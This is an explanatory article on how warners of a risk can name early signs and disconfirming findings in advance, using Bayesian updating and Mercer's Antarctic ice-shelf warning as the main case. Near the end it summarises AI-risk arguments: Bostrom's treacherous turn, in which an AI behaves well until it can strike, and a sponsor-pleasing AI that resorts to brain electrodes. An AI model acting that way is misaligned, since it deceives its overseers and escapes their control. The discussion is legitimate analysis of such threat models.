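# Naming early signs and disconfirming findings in advance when warning of a risk

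## What it means to commit to a risk warning in advance

A warner, here, is any person or body that publicly says a serious harm is likely enough to act on. Some warners also say, before anyone knows the outcome, which smaller events they expect to see first and which findings would make them less worried. These statements, called advance commitments, let other people check a warning while the harm is still years off. Versions of the practice exist in medicine, volcanology, betting and forecasting.

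John Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University, gave a clear early example in a paper on the West Antarctic ice sheet, published in *Nature* in January 1978. Much of that ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, as deep as 2,500 metres in places. Mercer argued that such ice survives only while ice shelves, the floating slabs that fringe the coast, hold it back. Shelves do not last where midsummer air warms to about freezing point. At the front of the two that matter most for West Antarctica, the Ross and the Filchner-Ronne, midsummer temperatures were about −4 to −5 °C, so about 5 °C of warming would endanger them. The most advanced climate model of the day projected more than 10 °C of warming at 80° south once atmospheric carbon dioxide had doubled. Mercer expected the doubling in about 50 years if fossil fuel use kept growing at its recent rate, and in about 200 if it stayed level.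 Without the shelves, the ice behind them would flow into the sea and raise sea level by about 5 metres. Benn and Sugden (2021) revisited the warning in *West Antarctic ice sheet and CO2 greenhouse effect* and credited Mercer with seeing that such ice sheets are uniquely vulnerable because initial warming can start a retreat that does not reverse.

Mercer also wrote that one warning sign of dangerous warming would be the breakup of ice shelves on both coasts of the Antarctic Peninsula, beginning with the northernmost and spreading south. The peninsula, which reaches north towards South America, is milder than the rest of the continent, so its shelves would reach their temperature limit first. He asked for regular satellite monitoring of four shelves: the one in Prince Gustav Channel on the east coast, and the Wordie, George VI and Wilkins shelves on the west.

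The most famous breakups were on the Larsen Ice Shelf, which runs down the eastern side of the Antarctic Peninsula in sections lettered from the north. In January 1995, after several summers of extreme surface melting, about 2,000 square kilometres of Larsen A shattered during a storm. Larsen B lost 2,717 square kilometres in the 35 days from 31 January 2002, according to *What happened to the Larsen Ice Shelf?* by the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. Meltwater had gathered in ponds on the surface and run into cracks. Because water is denser than ice, it forced the cracks deeper until the shelf broke.

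The early sign appeared, with ice shelves on the peninsula breaking up in roughly the order Mercer gave, but it is still undecided whether the disaster he warned of will follow. A floating shelf already displaces its own weight of water, so its loss does not raise the sea directly. Its loss does release the glaciers behind it, and NSIDC reports that those feeding Larsen B flowed two to six times faster afterwards. That confirmed one step in Mercer's argument. Yet the breakups on the peninsula have had little effect on sea level, and the Ross shelf, which is the outlet for several major glaciers of West Antarctica, is still in place. Informed people could accept that the sign had appeared and still doubt that the disaster would follow. The Independent credited Mercer with accurately predicting the breakups, but reported that David Vaughan and Chris Doake of the British Antarctic Survey could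 not be certain that global warming was the cause and did not expect a significant rise in sea level to result.

Later work has moved the most likely place of danger to two glaciers on the Amundsen Sea, Thwaites and Pine Island, where warm deep water melts the ice from below. *Present-day mass loss rates are a precursor for West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* (van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2025) reports ice-sheet simulations with the climate held at its present state. Both glaciers collapsed in every simulation. They retreated slowly for several centuries, then lost ice quickly for about 200 years, raising sea level by about 3 millimetres a year. In October 2026, UC Irvine (2026) described a model in which Thwaites adds up to 30 millimetres to sea level by 2100 with no further warming, twice earlier estimates. But SciTechDaily's *Something Unexpected Is Happening to Antarctica’s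 Collapsing Ice Cliffs* (2026), published the same month, reported satellite observations of ice cliffs that steadied after a rapid collapse, which counts against the assumption that such losses become self-sustaining.

### Signs for and against

Mercer's sentence about the peninsula was a precursor prediction, which states before the outcome an event that the warner expects on the way to the hazard. Its counterpart is a disconfirmation criterion, a finding that the warner says in advance would lower their credence in the hazard. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%.

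Mercer did not say what finding would show that his warning was wrong. He came closest when he acknowledged that better climate models might make the outlook less alarming, or more so. He also said that his case would be stronger if the ice sheet had been absent in the last warm period, some 120,000 years ago. But he did not say which model result would reassure him, or what he would conclude if the peninsula's ice shelves were all still intact in 2000.

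A criterion of this sort is most useful when evidence seems to contradict the warning, and Mercer already faced such evidence. Temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen since about 1940 while carbon dioxide kept rising. He cited the geochemist Wallace Broecker, who suspected that a natural cooling cycle was hiding a small warming. Outsiders have trouble telling whether an explanation offered after the fact is sound or just an excuse. But Broecker also forecast that the cooling would soon level out and rapid warming would follow. Others could check that forecast, and the warming did come.

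### Why the final outcome is a poor test

When a predicted disaster does not happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it and prevented the disaster. The absence of a disaster therefore does little to show whether the warning was right. This is called the prevention paradox, or sometimes the preparedness paradox. (Epidemiologists use "prevention paradox" to mean that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk.) Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerations because the predicted disaster never came. In the meantime, governments had agreed by treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone.

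If the disaster does happen, it confirms the warning too late to be of use. Mercer quoted the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who argued that people cannot safely let the atmosphere carry out the experiment first, because the carbon dioxide will stay in the air long after the result is known. A catastrophe is also usually a single event with a modest probability. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster this century at 10% already thinks it probably won't happen, so a century without one does not refute them.

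Prevention can also make early signs harder to interpret, but the problem is smaller because they often appear before prevention has had time to work. If the Antarctic Peninsula's ice shelves had still been intact in 1995, cuts in global emissions could not have been the reason, because emissions had kept rising. If the world had cut emissions sharply in 1980, intact shelves, like an intact ozone layer, could have meant either that the warning was wrong or that prevention had worked. A conditional prediction avoids this ambiguity. Mercer made his main forecast conditional by applying it only if fossil fuel use kept growing.

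### The four parts of a commitment

A complete commitment names an observation, a date by which it should appear, a rule for judging whether it has appeared, and how much confidence in the warning will then change. Mercer supplied only the observation, but he made it specific by giving the places and the order as well as the type of event. An order is harder to get right by luck than a bare claim that ice will break.

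Mercer gave a deadline only for the hazard itself. He wrote in 1978 that within fifty years, by 2028, the loss of West Antarctica's ice would be "imminent or in progress" if the trends and the models held. He gave no date for the ice shelves, so his accuracy on them depends on the year chosen for the check. In *Overview of areal changes of the ice shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula*, Cook and Vaughan (2010) measured twelve shelves by the same method. Their figures show that only Prince Gustav, of Mercer's four shelves, had lost half of its 1970s area by 1997. Wordie had also done so by 2001, but the other two had not by 2008.

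The third part is a resolution rule, the text that states in advance how people will judge a forecast or bet. Mercer wrote of "breakup" without saying how much ice a shelf had to lose. Three decades later, Cook and Vaughan set their own thresholds, using "significant retreat" when less than 70% of a shelf's original area remained and "total disintegration" when 10% or less remained.

| Ice shelf | On Mercer's list by name? | Area left in 2008/9 | Category under Cook and Vaughan's lines |
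|---|---|---|---|
| Prince Gustav | Yes | 1% | Total disintegration |
| Wordie | Yes | 10% | Total disintegration |
| Wilkins | Yes | 67% | Significant retreat |
| George VI | Yes | 93% | Neither |
| Larsen A | No | 10% | Total disintegration |
| Larsen B | No | 21% | Significant retreat |

Mercer scores four out of four if any loss of area counts, but only two if a shelf must have disintegrated. The Larsen shelf, usually cited in his favour, counts only under his broader phrase about both coasts. *Evidence of recent climatic warming on the eastern Antarctic Peninsula* listed its northern sections beside Wordie as the signs he had predicted. The southward order broadly held, with exceptions. The Müller shelf, the northernmost on the west side, still had half its area in 2008, while the neighbouring Jones shelf, slightly further south, had vanished.

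Even when people agree on a threshold, someone has to specify whose measurements count. An earlier survey put Wordie in 1989 at 35% of its original area, while Cook and Vaughan's areas for the same year give 58%. The difference is mostly because their record starts in 1947, when the shelf was smaller than in 1966, where the earlier survey starts. Two people who had bet on opposite sides of whether Wordie would lose half its area by 1989 could each have cited a respectable source to show they had won. Published sizes for the Larsen B collapse also differ, with NASA's *World of Change* giving 3,250 square kilometres, about a fifth more than NSIDC's figure.

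Mercer expressed his confidence in words, without giving a probability. He wrote that a major disaster "may be imminent or in progress" once carbon dioxide had doubled, and that the ice sheet was "likely to disintegrate in the rather near future". He did not say how much a breakup on the peninsula should change confidence in these claims, so readers in 1995 and 2002 had to decide that for themselves after the breakups had happened.

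With invented numbers, a complete version might have read as follows. If fossil fuel use keeps growing, at least two of the four shelves will have lost half of their 1974 area by the end of 2008, as measured by the US Geological Survey from satellite images. If that happens, Mercer's credence that West Antarctica will lose most of its ice within 500 years rises from 30% to 40%; otherwise it falls to 15%. The last clause supplies a disconfirmation criterion, which Mercer never wrote. The numbers have to fit how much more probable the breakups are if the warning is right than if it is wrong.

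Publishing in a dated journal protected Mercer from the suspicion that he had found his prediction after the event. Medical researchers go further with pre-registration, publicly recording a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analysis, with a date, before they see the data. But a date does not show whether a prediction was bold. Mercer knew from satellite images that about a quarter of the Wordie shelf had already broken away between 1966 and 1974, and he said so, calling the evidence of a southward retreat "not yet conclusive". Naming Wordie was therefore less risky than naming a shelf that had not changed. One way to measure the risk is to collect probabilities beforehand from people with no stake in the warning. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, now often fill that role. If such a group had given Wordie's breakup an 80% chance while thinking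 the wider warning improbable, the breakup would have been weak evidence for that warning.

### Precursors, correlates and triggers

Strictly, a precursor is part of the path to the hazard. The breakup of Thwaites's eastern ice shelf is a good example, because the shelf restrains the flow of the glacier whose collapse people fear. Live Science's *'Poised to disintegrate'* (May 2026) reported that Robert Larter, a marine geophysicist at the British Antarctic Survey, thought the shelf was very likely to break up within the year. His forecast includes a specific observation and a date, which is one more element than Mercer's had, but it still lacks a numerical probability and a rule for deciding what counts as a breakup.

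A mere correlate tends to appear alongside the hazard without leading to it, usually because the two share a cause. Mercer's peninsula ice shelves are closer to correlates than the word "precursor" suggests, because they do not hold back the West Antarctic ice sheet. He chose them as the place where a dangerous warming would show first. They also provided a test of his mechanism when the glaciers behind Larsen B sped up.

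The difference matters in practice because a correlate stops being informative when its causes no longer change along with those of the predicted harm. The Larsen breakups largely halted in 2006, and the peninsula's temperatures held steady or fell slightly in the 2010s, so anyone watching only the peninsula might have relaxed. Meanwhile, warm seawater was still melting ice on the Amundsen coast. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a retreat of up to 1.2 kilometres a year in the line where Thwaites Glacier lifts off its bed and begins to float. Even on the peninsula, ice loss may not have reflected air temperature alone, since Cook and Vaughan note evidence that the ocean had thinned some of the shelves before they retreated.

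A threshold that triggers action differs from both an early sign and a disconfirming finding. It is a level at which somebody has agreed in advance to act, such as the sea level at which a city will start building a barrier. The city sets that level based on the barrier's cost and construction time, and the sea may reach it without changing how likely anyone thinks an Antarctic collapse is. Glaciologists learned a good deal from the loss of the Larsen B ice shelf about how glaciers respond when a shelf collapses, but Mercer had attached no action to that loss beyond continued monitoring.

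## How much an early sign should change a belief

When an early sign appears, such as the breakup of an ice shelf, the likelihood ratio determines how much confidence in the warning should rise. This ratio is the probability of the sign if the warning is right divided by its probability if the warning is wrong. If the sign was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and confidence should not change, even if the sign is dramatic.

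Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, converts the ratio into a new credence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), one version of the rule amounts to this:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

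Suppose a reader has 20% credence that a warning is right, meaning that the danger is real and will probably lead to disaster if nobody acts. The early sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the warning is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. Seeing the sign raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, which is a credence of 40%. If the deadline passes without the sign, the likelihood ratio is 20% to 70%, or about 0.29, and credence falls to about 6.7%.

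In whole numbers, out of 100 such warnings, 20 are right and 80 are wrong. The sign follows 16 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones, so 16 of the 40 warnings it follows are right. Of the 60 warnings it doesn't follow, only 4 are right.

Statisticians would call a sign that doubles a reader's credence weak evidence. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a conventional scale on which a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence. The sign's absence, with a ratio of 1 to 3.5, is "moderate" evidence against the warning. The invented cases below show how other signs would change a credence of 20%.

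| Kind of sign | Probability if the warning is right | Probability if it is wrong | Credence if the sign appears | Credence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 80% | 30% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Seldom seen in a false alarm | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Rare but telling | 10% | 1% | 71% | 18.5% |
| Likely to happen anyway | 95% | 85% | 22% | 7.7% |

Capturing a document that gives the date of an invasion should cause great alarm, but the lack of one should reassure people only slightly, because most invasions would leave no such document to find.

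Readers who accept the same two probabilities can still reach very different conclusions. In the worked example, someone who starts at 60% rises to 80% or falls to 30%, while a sceptic who starts at 2% rises to about 5% or falls to 0.6%. According to the encyclopedia article, people who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on how well it predicts the data, because they know the relevant frequencies or because the hypothesis logically entails the result. That helps less with unprecedented disasters, because nobody has observed enough ice sheets to know how often nearby shelves break up first. The two probabilities in the example are judgements too, but publishing them gives critics something definite to dispute.

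### Why alarm and reassurance have to balance

A warning that is right must be right either with the sign or without it. Today's credence is therefore the sum of two parts: the probability that the sign appears and the warning is right, and the probability that the sign does not appear and the warning is right. Each part equals the probability of that observation multiplied by the credence a person would hold after making it. This gives

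today's credence = P(sign) × credence if it appears + P(no sign) × credence if it does not

In the example, the sign has a 40% chance of appearing, so the sum is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 6.7% = 16% + 4% = 20%, the original probability. The 40% chance of a 20-point rise offsets the 60% chance of a 13.3-point fall. Someone who would be more worried if the sign appeared must therefore be less worried if it doesn't, unless they were already certain whether it would appear.

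Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the rule its popular name. His essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) illustrates it with the example of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. In these trials, a bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Fear and calm in prison were both signs of guilt too. Spee noticed the contradiction because he had met many of the accused, whereas someone following a single trial would hear only one of the two arguments. Yudkowsky argued that this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. The underlying mathematics is much older than the essay, and LessWrong's reference page of the same title lists "law of total expectation" among the rule's other names.

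People who worry about AI have broken the rule as well. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* recalls a 2018 conversation in which one of them would let evidence increase their alarm but would take reassurance only from abstract reasoning. Carlsmith granted that the remark was casual, but wrote that this was "not how it works". A warner can honestly avoid the rule only by saying that the sign is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, as some who expect no early signs do, but then seeing the sign cannot support the warning.

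The rule also lets outsiders check a commitment for consistency. In the invented version of Mercer's warning, credence started at 30% and would rise to 40% if the breakups were seen or fall to 15% if they were not. Those numbers are consistent only if the overall probability of seeing the breakups was 60%. If the warner had promised to rise to 40% on seeing them but stay at 30% otherwise, the numbers would have been consistent only if that probability was zero.

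Carlsmith found a mistake of his own by similar reasoning. He had published a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. These implied that once such systems had arrived, he would put the danger at only about 8%. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

People can sometimes predict which way their credence will probably move, even though the average of their possible future credences, weighted by likelihood, should equal their current one. Carlsmith, borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, imagined a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death starts at 8%. It will probably rise to 10%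 when no sign appears, but there is a 20% chance that it will drop to zero. The fixed average still limits how much alarm a person can expect. Nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold, because the average would then exceed today's figure. A sceptic who puts a danger at 1% but expects to take it seriously once the experts do therefore has to ask how likely the experts are to change their minds.

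Philosophers of probability call a closely related principle Reflection. As Spohn (2023) describes it, Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a person's probability for a claim today, conditional on their holding a certain probability for it tomorrow, should equal tomorrow's probability. If someone treats every possible later credence this way, the averaging rule follows. Critics objected with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would derange him and had no reason to defer to what he would then believe. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them while generalising the principle, and Spohn writes that philosophers now accept it only with restrictions. Someone warning of a risk faces the same difficulty if they expect frightening news coverage, rather than new information, to raise their credence. Carlsmith compared this to a fear of flying, where a nervous passenger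 who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board should not raise their estimate beforehand.

### What a quiet outcome shows once people have acted

A numerical example can illustrate the prevention paradox. Suppose the probability of disaster is 90% if the warning is right and nobody acts, 10% if it is right and people act, and zero if it is wrong. The reader again starts by giving the warning a 20% chance of being right.

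When nobody acts, the chance of avoiding disaster is 10% if the warning is right and 100% if it is wrong, so a quiet outcome lowers credence in the warning from 20% to about 2%. When people do act, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90% even if the warning is right, so a quiet outcome lowers credence only to about 18%. Because the overall chance of disaster is just 2% when people act, years of waiting will probably change the reader's credence by less than two percentage points.

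These figures assume that everyone agrees the action would work. A critic who thinks it was useless will interpret the absence of a disaster as though nobody had acted, and will lower their estimate to 2%. Someone who gives even odds that it worked will arrive at 11%. The argument over the warning therefore becomes an argument over the remedy, and the absence of a disaster does little to settle either. The critic who called the ozone warnings exaggerated needed to show that the treaty had made no difference, which the absence of a disaster could not show.

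A precursor largely avoids the problem if people observe it before they respond. Suppose the sign appears, credence rises to 40%, and people then act and the disaster does not come. The quiet outcome lowers credence only to 37.5%, so most of the rise remains, provided the sign affects the chance of disaster only through whether the warning is right. If people respond first, their response can make the precursor less informative too. Suppose their action halves the sign's probability from 80% to 40% when the warning is right, and leaves it at 30% when the warning is wrong. If the sign does not appear, credence then falls to about 18%, instead of the 6.7% it would reach without the action.

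Some other signs remain useful after people have acted on a warning, because those actions cannot affect the signs. For example, the glaciers behind Larsen B sped up after losing their ice shelf, and no cut in emissions would change how a glacier responds to that loss. Signs like this usually test only one step in the argument.

### Shared causes and missing deadlines

A second early sign should change a belief only to the extent that it adds new information, so the probabilities to use for it are those that hold once the first sign has appeared. Suppose two precursors each have the probabilities in the worked example. If neither makes the other more likely once it is known whether the warning is right, seeing both raises credence to 64%. If the second always accompanies the first, credence stays at 40%. In an intermediate case, the second sign might have a 90% probability after the first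 if the warning is right and 80% if it is wrong, which would raise credence from 40% to only about 43%.

Mercer's four ice shelves lay along one peninsula under much the same warming air, so they were not four separate tests. A warm spell with no consequences for West Antarctica could have broken several of them. Likewise, if three shelves survive the same run of cool summers, that does not count as three separate findings against the warning. When the signs are independent, one present and one absent lowers credence in the warning from 20% to 16% in this example.

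Deadlines matter because the absence of a sign becomes informative only as time runs out. Suppose the precursor, if it appears at all, is equally likely to appear in any of the next ten years. Credence should fall to 15% after five years without it and to 6.7% after ten. If the person who gave the warning then says the window was really twenty years, their credence would still be 15%. Someone who never gave a date can extend the window like this repeatedly.

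A long window also makes a sign weaker evidence, because over enough decades many signs will appear whether or not the warning is right. In the last row of the table above, the sign has a 95% probability if the warning is right and 85% if it is wrong, so seeing it raises credence by only two percentage points. An undated prediction that some ice shelf will break up is close to this case.

### Severe tests

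The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory should be judged by how well it survives serious attempts to prove it wrong, so a risky prediction is a better test than a safe one. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example, retold by van Dongen and colleagues, of two theories about next month's rain. One predicts rain on exactly three days, and the other predicts rain only on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days would fit the first prediction and just one would fit the second, so the second theory's success would be much more impressive.

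Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, developed this into a theory of severe testing. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, starts from a minimum requirement that if a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". The fuller version, which Mayo (2025) restates in *Severe Testing*, requires that the claim agree with the data and that there be a high probability it would not have passed so well if it were false. In the worked example, a false warning would fail the test only 70% of the time, which makes the test rather lenient. A sign with a 5% probability of appearing if the warning were false would make the test severe.

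Mayo's main complaint against Bayesian tests is that a likelihood ratio is the same whether someone stated the hypothesis beforehand or built it to fit the data. Suppose a warner has ten independent signs in mind, each with a 30% chance of appearing if the warning is wrong. The chance that at least one will appear anyway is 97%. If the warner reports only that sign, a reader who applies the likelihood ratio for a single sign will double their credence because of a test that the warning could hardly fail.

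Van Dongen and colleagues agree that the ratio is the same, but they want researchers to consider severity earlier, when choosing hypotheses and designing the test. They measure it by how strong the evidence from a test is likely to be in either direction, an idea related to the value-of-information scores that AI forecasters have used to rank questions. Mayo replies that this leaves severity out of the judgement people make once the data are in. The two sides disagree less about warnings than it seems. A Bayesian who knows about all ten signs can calculate the probability that the warner would have had something to report, and the likelihood ratio for that is barely above 1. Outsiders usually do not know how many signs the warner considered, but they would if the warner published a list in advance, so both sides have reason to want one.

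She also objects to comparing a claim with only one rival. A single white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it says little about whether the true figure is 90% or 30%. "The warning is wrong" can also cover several possibilities. The Antarctic Peninsula may be warming while West Antarctica is safe, in which case the shelves have an 80% probability of breaking up, the same as if the warning is right. Or there may be no serious warming, in which case the probability is 5%. If the second possibility is twice as likely as the first, the average is the 30% used in the worked example. A breakup is then strong evidence against the second possibility, with a ratio of 16, but no evidence against the first. Someone who thinks West Antarctica is safe would therefore not have to change their mind about the disaster even if every shelf on the peninsula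 collapsed.

Severity has limits as a guide to action. Van Dongen and colleagues criticise an example of Mayo's in which a plant discharges cooling water that becomes an emergency for the ecosystem at 153 °F. The average of 100 measurements is 152 °F, with a margin of error of about one degree. By Mayo's formula, the claim that the water has passed 153 °F has a severity of only 16%, so it is poorly tested. The formula gives the same 16% whether the water is normally at 150 °F or at 100 °F, yet in the second case anyone in charge would want to act at once. Mayo's distinction between well-tested and probable claims partly answers the criticism, because a claim can be probable even when the data have hardly tested it. A 20% chance of catastrophe may justify expensive precautions even if the warning has not yet passed a severe test, but the warner should not describe it as though it had.

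### What Popper and Bayes would ask of a warner

In its simplest form, Popper's demand is that the warner name an observation that the warning rules out, and withdraw the warning if that observation is made. Under Bayes' rule, this means giving the early sign a 100% probability if the warning is right, so that its absence reduces credence in the warning to zero. Few warners could honestly give a sign that probability. Mercer might have been right about West Antarctica even if the peninsula's ice shelves had survived the century, for instance because warm seawater melted ice along the Amundsen coast first. Mayo, who follows Popper in most things, accepts that refutation in science is nearly always statistical.

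A Bayesian instead asks the warner to state their present credence, the sign's probability if the warning is right and if it is wrong, and the date by which it should appear. If the prediction fails, the warner may keep some belief but must lower it by a definite amount. This suits uncertain warnings better, but it also makes evasion easier. A warner could say that a sign has a 50% probability if the warning is right and 45% if it is wrong. The sign's absence would then lower credence only from 20% to 18.5%, so the warner has committed to very little. Asking Popper's question, "What would make you give this up?", quickly exposes the problem. A warner who cannot name a single decisive finding can still answer with a combination, such as three independent signs that all fail to appear by their deadlines. With the probabilities in the worked example, that would lower credence from 20% to about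 0.6%.

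## Warnings that predict no early signs

Some people who warn about AI expect the years before a disaster to look much like the years before a good outcome. They fear a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, with aims its makers did not intend. Such a system would have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off. People who expect a disaster and people who don't therefore both predict good behaviour, so seeing it does little to show who is right.

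### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagined driverless trucks and military drones that sometimes kill people by mistake. As engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and the public concludes from sound data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment and find that it behaves better as it gets smarter. They let it out, and it turns on them. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike "without warning or provocation".

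The AI need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom also described a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving good answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would do the job better. Until then, it has no hidden plan for anyone to detect.

Suppose a reader thinks the warning has a 20% chance of being right, and that an AI has a 95% chance of behaving well in tests if the warning is wrong and 90% if it is right. Good behaviour would lower the reader's 20% only to about 19%, while bad behaviour would raise it to 33%. The treacherous turn explains why good behaviour should reassure people so little, but it gives them no reason to worry in the first place. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)*, a 2014 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, accordingly presents it as a reply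 to an obvious objection to the case for doom.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would ever convince everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing about it. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned calm responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that people obey it because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. With AGI, he wrote, there may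 be smoke, but it is "always going to be arguable". Even leading experts can miss the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

The essay therefore allows for evidence that should change a careful reader's mind. Yudkowsky said he had changed his own mind when the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, because its methods looked more general than he had expected. But he ruled out agreement about what such evidence means. An advance commitment can create some of that agreement, at least among the people who sign it. One commenter on the essay suggested asking AI researchers what their personal fire alarm would be.

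Yudkowsky had tried something similar at a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panellists to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could say what would be impossible in ten years should have some two-year predictions ready. His critics later asked him for similar predictions.

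### The charge that doom cannot be tested

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange aims that nobody chose. They also argue that engineers will have only one try at getting a superintelligence right, because any method tested on AI too weak to kill everyone must then work on AI that can.

On the book's website, they answer the question *Will there be warning shots?* with "Maybe". They reason that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy attempts first, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People could then blame the disaster on a terrorist who had used the AI, or on the AI being too stupid.

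In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied on behalf of their company, Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI. They accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they want the forecast to follow from a theory supported by evidence. They call a theory of how AI learns "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems.

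Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence because companies train their systems to produce it. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could explain away any kindness this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet always found that the new evidence fitted their theory.

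How much the lack of discovered plots should reassure people depends mostly on how likely that lack would be if the warning were right. Suppose someone starts with 20% credence in the warning and thinks there was a 99% chance of finding no plots by late 2025 if it is wrong. If the chance was only 30% with the warning right, their credence should fall to 7%. If it was 90%, their credence should fall only to 18.5%. S.K., in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives a reason for the higher figure, which is that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair point, but it would have been more convincing as a prediction made before anyone had looked for plots.

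A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies leave a person about as suspicious as before, which for most colleagues means hardly at all. Yudkowsky and Soares start out much more suspicious of AI because they think most of the goals that could make an AI act friendly would lead to disaster if it pursued them with great power. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control.

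Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain knows, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is closer to the way people learn. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also doubt that there will be only one try. They expect AI to pass through a stage in which it is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, like Microsoft today, and in which engineers can find and fix problems.

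### Replies to the charge

A claim can be impossible to test today and still be true, as defenders of the warning reply. But observations that fit both views equally well can neither raise nor lower confidence in the warning, which is a problem for anyone who is nearly certain of it. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but objects to Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98%. Going from 20% to 98% requires evidence about 200 times more probable if the warning is right than if it is wrong.

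When a warning predicts no early signs, the case for it has to rest on reasoning. A reader who discussed Barnett and colleagues' essay on the EA Forum argued that logical arguments are legitimate evidence, especially about behaviour that may not appear until systems are very capable. This is reasonable, but an argument that depends on many steps can be weak even when each step is likely. If five independent steps are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%.

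Another reply is that some events give no sign beforehand. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute looks the same just before it decays as it did at the start. A physicist cannot predict when it will decay, but can be almost certain that it will do so within an hour, because physicists have measured the decay of many other such atoms. No one has similar measurements of superintelligences, so the example shows that a disaster could come without warning but gives no reason to be confident that one will come.

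Defenders also say that the demand for predictions applies equally to people who forecast safety. Suppose someone gives a warning 20% credence, and a sign has a 35% probability if the warning is right and 30% if it is wrong. Seeing the sign would raise their credence to 22.6%, and not seeing it would lower it to 18.8%, so neither result would help either side much. The evidence can matter more when one side makes a firmer prediction. If optimists had given a 95% chance that AI assistants would be cooperative and warners had given 50%, cooperative assistants would cut credence in the warning from 20% to about 12%.

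Barnett and colleagues forecast that dangerous tendencies will show up while people can still correct them. But they do not say what finding would make them abandon that forecast, which is the same omission they criticise in others.

### What such a warner can still commit to

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that signs are useless to people who have no theory for reading them. Their example is the tourist submersible Titan, which the company OceanGate fitted with sensors to monitor strain in the carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the readings changed permanently. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

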